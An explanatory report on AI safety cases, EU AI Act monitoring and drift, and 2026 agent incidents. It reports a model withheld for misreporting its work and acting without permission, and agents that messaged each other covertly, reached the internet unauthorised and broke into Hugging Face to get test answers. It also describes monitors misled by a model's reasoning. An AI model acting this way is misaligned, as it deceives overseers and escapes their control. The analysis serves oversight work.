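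In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticised the safety cases that developers of the most advanced AI models had begun to use. These safety cases mainly justify a decision to release a finished model, often on the grounds that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but also rely on design decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case early and keep updating it until they withdraw the system.

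They also object that a published template about cyberattacks links evidence directly to a claim, without an argument connecting the two. For example, a model's failure to complete ten hacking exercises supports a claim about real attacks only if someone explains why the exercises are representative of them.

Developers of large models have a partial excuse for relying more on tests to show that their systems are safe. An engineer can often say which part keeps an engine from failing, but nobody can reliably identify the training decision that makes a model honest. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for such systems. The recruitment provider has a much weaker excuse, because it chose the agent's tools and can explain how those choices prevent harm.

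The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects for a different reason. He argues that writing safety cases has bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People whose job is to argue that a product is safe may indeed overlook signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. They also warn against "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. To make this less likely, the provider could give someone outside the product team the authority to review the case and delay the release.

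### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations about the safeguards for the company's most capable models, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company as saying the model fell short on safety. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its immediate predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes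 went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Both problems would weaken other safeguards. A user who receives a false report may not know that anything needs reversing, and a policy of requiring confirmation fails if the model acts without it. Overall residual risk could therefore have risen more than the two test results suggested.

The decision shows that a company can hold back a more capable product when it fails an internal standard. But OpenAI set that standard and judged the results itself, and it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. A small recruitment company with one product and no earlier version to sell would find this much harder.

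## Monitoring, incidents and changes after release

A provider must decide whether to release an agent before seeing how it behaves with real users. The AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting evidence during use and to use it to update the risk analysis under step (c) of Article 9.

### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. CEN's draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), requires logs detailed enough for the provider or an authority to reconstruct how the system was working and verify that it was still the version on the market and still operating within its intended purpose. For the recruitment agent, this would mean recording the model version, every tool call, the text that led to each call and the agent's memory at that moment.

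The draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. This is useful for agents because an omission produces no tool call. For example, an interview invitation might never lead to an interview.

The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Where the harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep them until someone can identify and trace the harm. Applicants may take years to notice a pattern of discrimination, but data protection law limits how long anyone may store their details.

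Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for monitoring the system after release. Clause 12 of the draft risk management standard divides this work into collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it, according to the contents list from iTeh Standards. The recruitment provider depends heavily on employers for this information, because employers see the recruiters' corrections and the applicants' complaints.

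Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
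- serious harm to property or the environment

The third kind is the most likely for a recruitment agent. An unfair ranking that breaks no such obligation does not have to be reported, even if somebody misses out on a job because of it.

According to the law firm Jones Walker, incidents must be reported within two to 15 days, depending on their type and severity. The general limit is 15 days, but a widespread infringement affecting people in several EU countries must be reported within two days. Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring and reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026. Because these duties concern high-risk systems, they should have little effect on the recruitment agent before the rest of the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

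### One failure, from log entry to new test

Suppose the recruitment agent has been in use for four months. It sends interview invitations and, if an applicant declines, offers the slot to the next person in the ranking. A monitoring report shows that the agent released 31 of 1,200 slots within a minute of sending the invitation, although few people turn down an interview that quickly.

An analyst finds in the logs that in 28 of the 31 cases the agent had just received an automatic reply, such as a notice that the applicant was on parental leave until March. The agent took it for a refusal. Every tool worked correctly, and the recruiter saw only a note that the applicant was unavailable. None of the 28 applicants complained, because they assumed they had answered too late.

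The provider adds the failure to its risk management file:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Log | The agent released the slot 40 seconds after the invitation, following an automatic reply |
| Hazard | An agent that treats messages written by software as applicants' decisions |
| Hazardous situation | An applicant who wants the job has lost the slot without knowing why |
| Harm | People on parental or sick leave lose interviews more often than others |
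| Measure | The calendar tool releases a slot only if the applicant declines through a link or a recruiter confirms |
| Test | Invented applicants send automatic replies in several languages, and others send real refusals |

A filter for automatic replies would have been quicker to build, but the link also covers other messages that the agent might misread. The test includes real refusals because, if an applicant declines by ordinary email, the new rule keeps the slot blocked until a recruiter looks at it.

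The provider also has to search other employers' logs, put the affected applicants back into consideration where the vacancy is still open, and determine whether it must report the incident. It may well have to, since EU law protects people on parental leave from discrimination.

Its old risk estimate needs correcting too. If those 1,200 invitations came from 12,000 applications, the failure occurred in 0.23% of episodes. This is above the upper limit of 0.15% estimated from the test, which had no severe failures in 2,000 episodes. However, none of the invented applicants in that test went on leave.

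### Drift and the legal test for a modified system

The agent had misread automatic replies since its release. Other failures develop later, because an agent's behaviour can drift, or gradually move away from what the provider assessed. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases of drift.

In the first case, the agent adapts in ways the provider foresaw, tested and documented, such as choosing among its listed tools or using what it read earlier in a session. Such adaptation does not modify the system in the legal sense.

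In the second, the agent keeps learning, for example by updating the model's internal values from recruiters' corrections. If the original assessment did not cover this learning, the resulting changes may require a new assessment.

The third case is emergent change, which nobody planned and possibly nobody has noticed. The agent finds new ways of combining its tools, or notes in its memory slowly alter how it works.

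In each case, the system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements, if it has undergone a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, has a similar test for software. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, an update creates a new product if three conditions hold:

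1. It changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased.
3. Someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

Both tests work well if the provider replaces the agent's language model on 1 March. The change has a date, someone decided to make it, and the provider can compare the old version with the new one.

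Suppose the agent saves 400 notes on recruiters' preferences over a year and slowly begins to favour graduates of two universities, though no single note makes much difference. There is no obvious day on which to compare the agent before and after, and nobody has supplied a new product, so the Blue Guide's third condition is hard to apply. Article 3(23) has no such condition, but somebody still has to decide when many small changes add up to a substantial one. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

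They propose saving versions of the agent's working state (its tools, memory and rules) at regular intervals. The provider could then score the same applications using the memory from March and from November. If the scores differ by more than they do between repeated runs with the same memory, the change in memory is the likely cause.

### How studies measure drift

Research on measuring drift in agents is at an early stage. Rath, cited by Nannini and colleagues, introduces an Agent Stability Index and distinguishes drift in meaning, in coordination between agents and in behaviour. Rath finds that agents' performance declines at an uneven rate, so current monitoring can easily miss the decline. These results come from simulations and theoretical modelling, so they do not show how fast agents drift in real companies.

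Measurements can mislead when every test case has the same correct answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%, but their test contained only primes. Critics pointed out that the model had mostly switched from calling every number prime to calling every number not prime. In a revised test that also included non-primes, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Similarly, a recruitment provider that monitored its agent only with strong applications would notice if the agent became too harsh, but not if it became too generous.

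Drift also takes a long time to detect from real applications. Suppose the agent invited 20% of applicants over 60 when it was released, and the true rate has since fallen to 15%. The provider would need about 470 applications from that age group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall with an ordinary statistical test. At 100 a month, that would take almost five months, and the fall might still be due to a change in who applies.

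The provider can get an answer sooner by testing a copy of the agent, with its current memory, on the same invented applications every week. It should compare the scores with those at release, because the change from one week to the next may be too small to trigger an alarm.

### Whether an agent with untraceable drift can comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market unless they can trace its drift. A provider that cannot tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed cannot show that it meets the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.

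The April 2026 paper described these requirements as already binding, but the high-risk duties were not due to apply until August, and legislators then postponed them. For recruitment agents, the paper's conclusion is therefore a prediction about December 2027, when the duties are now due to apply to them.

The claim is persuasive as a prediction, provided that "untraceable" is read reasonably. No monitoring detects every change, so a strict reading would rule out almost any agent with a lasting memory. A more workable test is whether the provider would notice a harmful change in time to act on it.

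Tracing also matters less where another control limits the harm. An agent without permission to send rejections cannot send them, however much its behavior drifts. But access controls cannot keep its scores fair, so tracing still matters for the ranking.

Gardhouse and colleagues see the same problem but attribute more of it to the law. They argue that the Act is implicitly based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that policymakers will have to change their approach. For the recruitment agent, it seems reasonable to change the product to fit the law, because the provider can delete the notes when a vacancy closes and lose little. This is harder for a personal assistant that is useful mainly because it remembers its user.

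### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to a medical device before they are made. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

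A similar plan for the recruitment agent might allow the provider to install a newer version of the language model if it passes the full set of tests, no age group's error rate exceeds a stated limit, and the old version remains available. The plan would not cover adding a code interpreter.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains a shorter version of this idea. If a system continues to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan for medical devices, whereas providers of recruitment software generally do their own assessment.

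Neither approach covers unplanned changes. A provider can still bring some drift within the plan by setting limits on it. For example, the plan could allow the agent to keep up to 50 notes per vacancy and its weekly test scores to move by at most two points. If the agent exceeded either limit, the provider would have to stop and reassess it.

### What incident databases count

A provider can also learn from other companies' failures. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies on people to submit reports and on editors to group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that draws on news stories and uses AI to write summaries. MITRE, which publishes the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, also runs a scheme for companies to share security incidents anonymously.

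Incident counts depend on what counts as one case. The OECD recorded the break-ins by Anthropic's models during hacking exercises twice, in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated 30 July, and in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September. Anthropic eventually counted four incidents, one of which consisted of four separate runs, for a total of seven runs.

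These counts can't be converted into rates because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out without trouble. Recorded cases could rise because agents have become less safe, because more people use them, or because journalists report a larger share of incidents.

The best-known agent failures of 2025 and 2026 involve deleted data, leaked passwords and break-ins. These failures become known because they leave visible damage or because security researchers look for them. An applicant who loses an interview because of an automatic reply has no evidence to show a journalist. Incident databases are therefore much more useful to a recruitment provider for analysing security risks than for analysing discrimination.

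Even dramatic failures can go unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's failures happened in January 2026, but the company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar case in July.

### Agents that got out of their test environments

OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

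| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in shared internal software |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team observes both kinds of activity |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage |
| 5–8 July | Staff close a known route and rebuild the software, and hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents are again exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
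| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it discloses their role |

The agents were looking for answers to their test exercises. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

OpenAI had the first evidence about seven weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand how significant the communication was. In terms of clause 12, the company had collected the information but had not got it to the people who needed to review it. The leaders then fixed the software without recognising the behaviour, and the agents found another way within days.

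In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the digital policy expert Anselm Küsters argues that the important question now is whether a system can return to the same faulty state by another route. He also doubts that companies can rely on monitoring models' written reasoning, because useful alerts are hard to pick out among millions of records. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, a million harmless runs produce 1,000 false alarms. If the monitor also caught ten real cases, they would make up about 1% of everything flagged.

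Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the worst of its incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

The company itself had made a related mistake in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An agent's explanation of its own failure should therefore go into the risk file as a hypothesis.

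Anthropic had never run a pre-release test in which the exercise showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and had no permitted solution. It has now added one. In a recreation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%, though Anthropic is unsure how well this predicts behaviour outside a simulation.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

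The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. That month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September it was also looking into a case from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

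OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

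Article 2(8) may give the companies a defence, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Küsters argues that this exclusion probably puts the Hugging Face incident outside the Act's reporting duties, since the model mainly responsible was unreleased and the test was internal. The duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents with the most advanced models applies to models on the market.

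Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Another argument for the Commission's side is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did act on real systems. However, the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins, which weakens the argument.

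The stronger argument concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI (2026) contrasts it with the "pre-release model" also involved. The test produced new evidence about Sol's risks, which OpenAI had to assess and reduce if Sol was already on the EU market. The exemption might cover the test but not allow OpenAI to ignore the results.

A recruitment provider faces a smaller version of this gap. Article 73 covers systems on the market, so the provider does not have to report a serious failure in its own simulation, though it must report one in an authorised trial with real applicants. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how AI companies should report serious incidents that happen before release. The comparison is with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in ordinary service.
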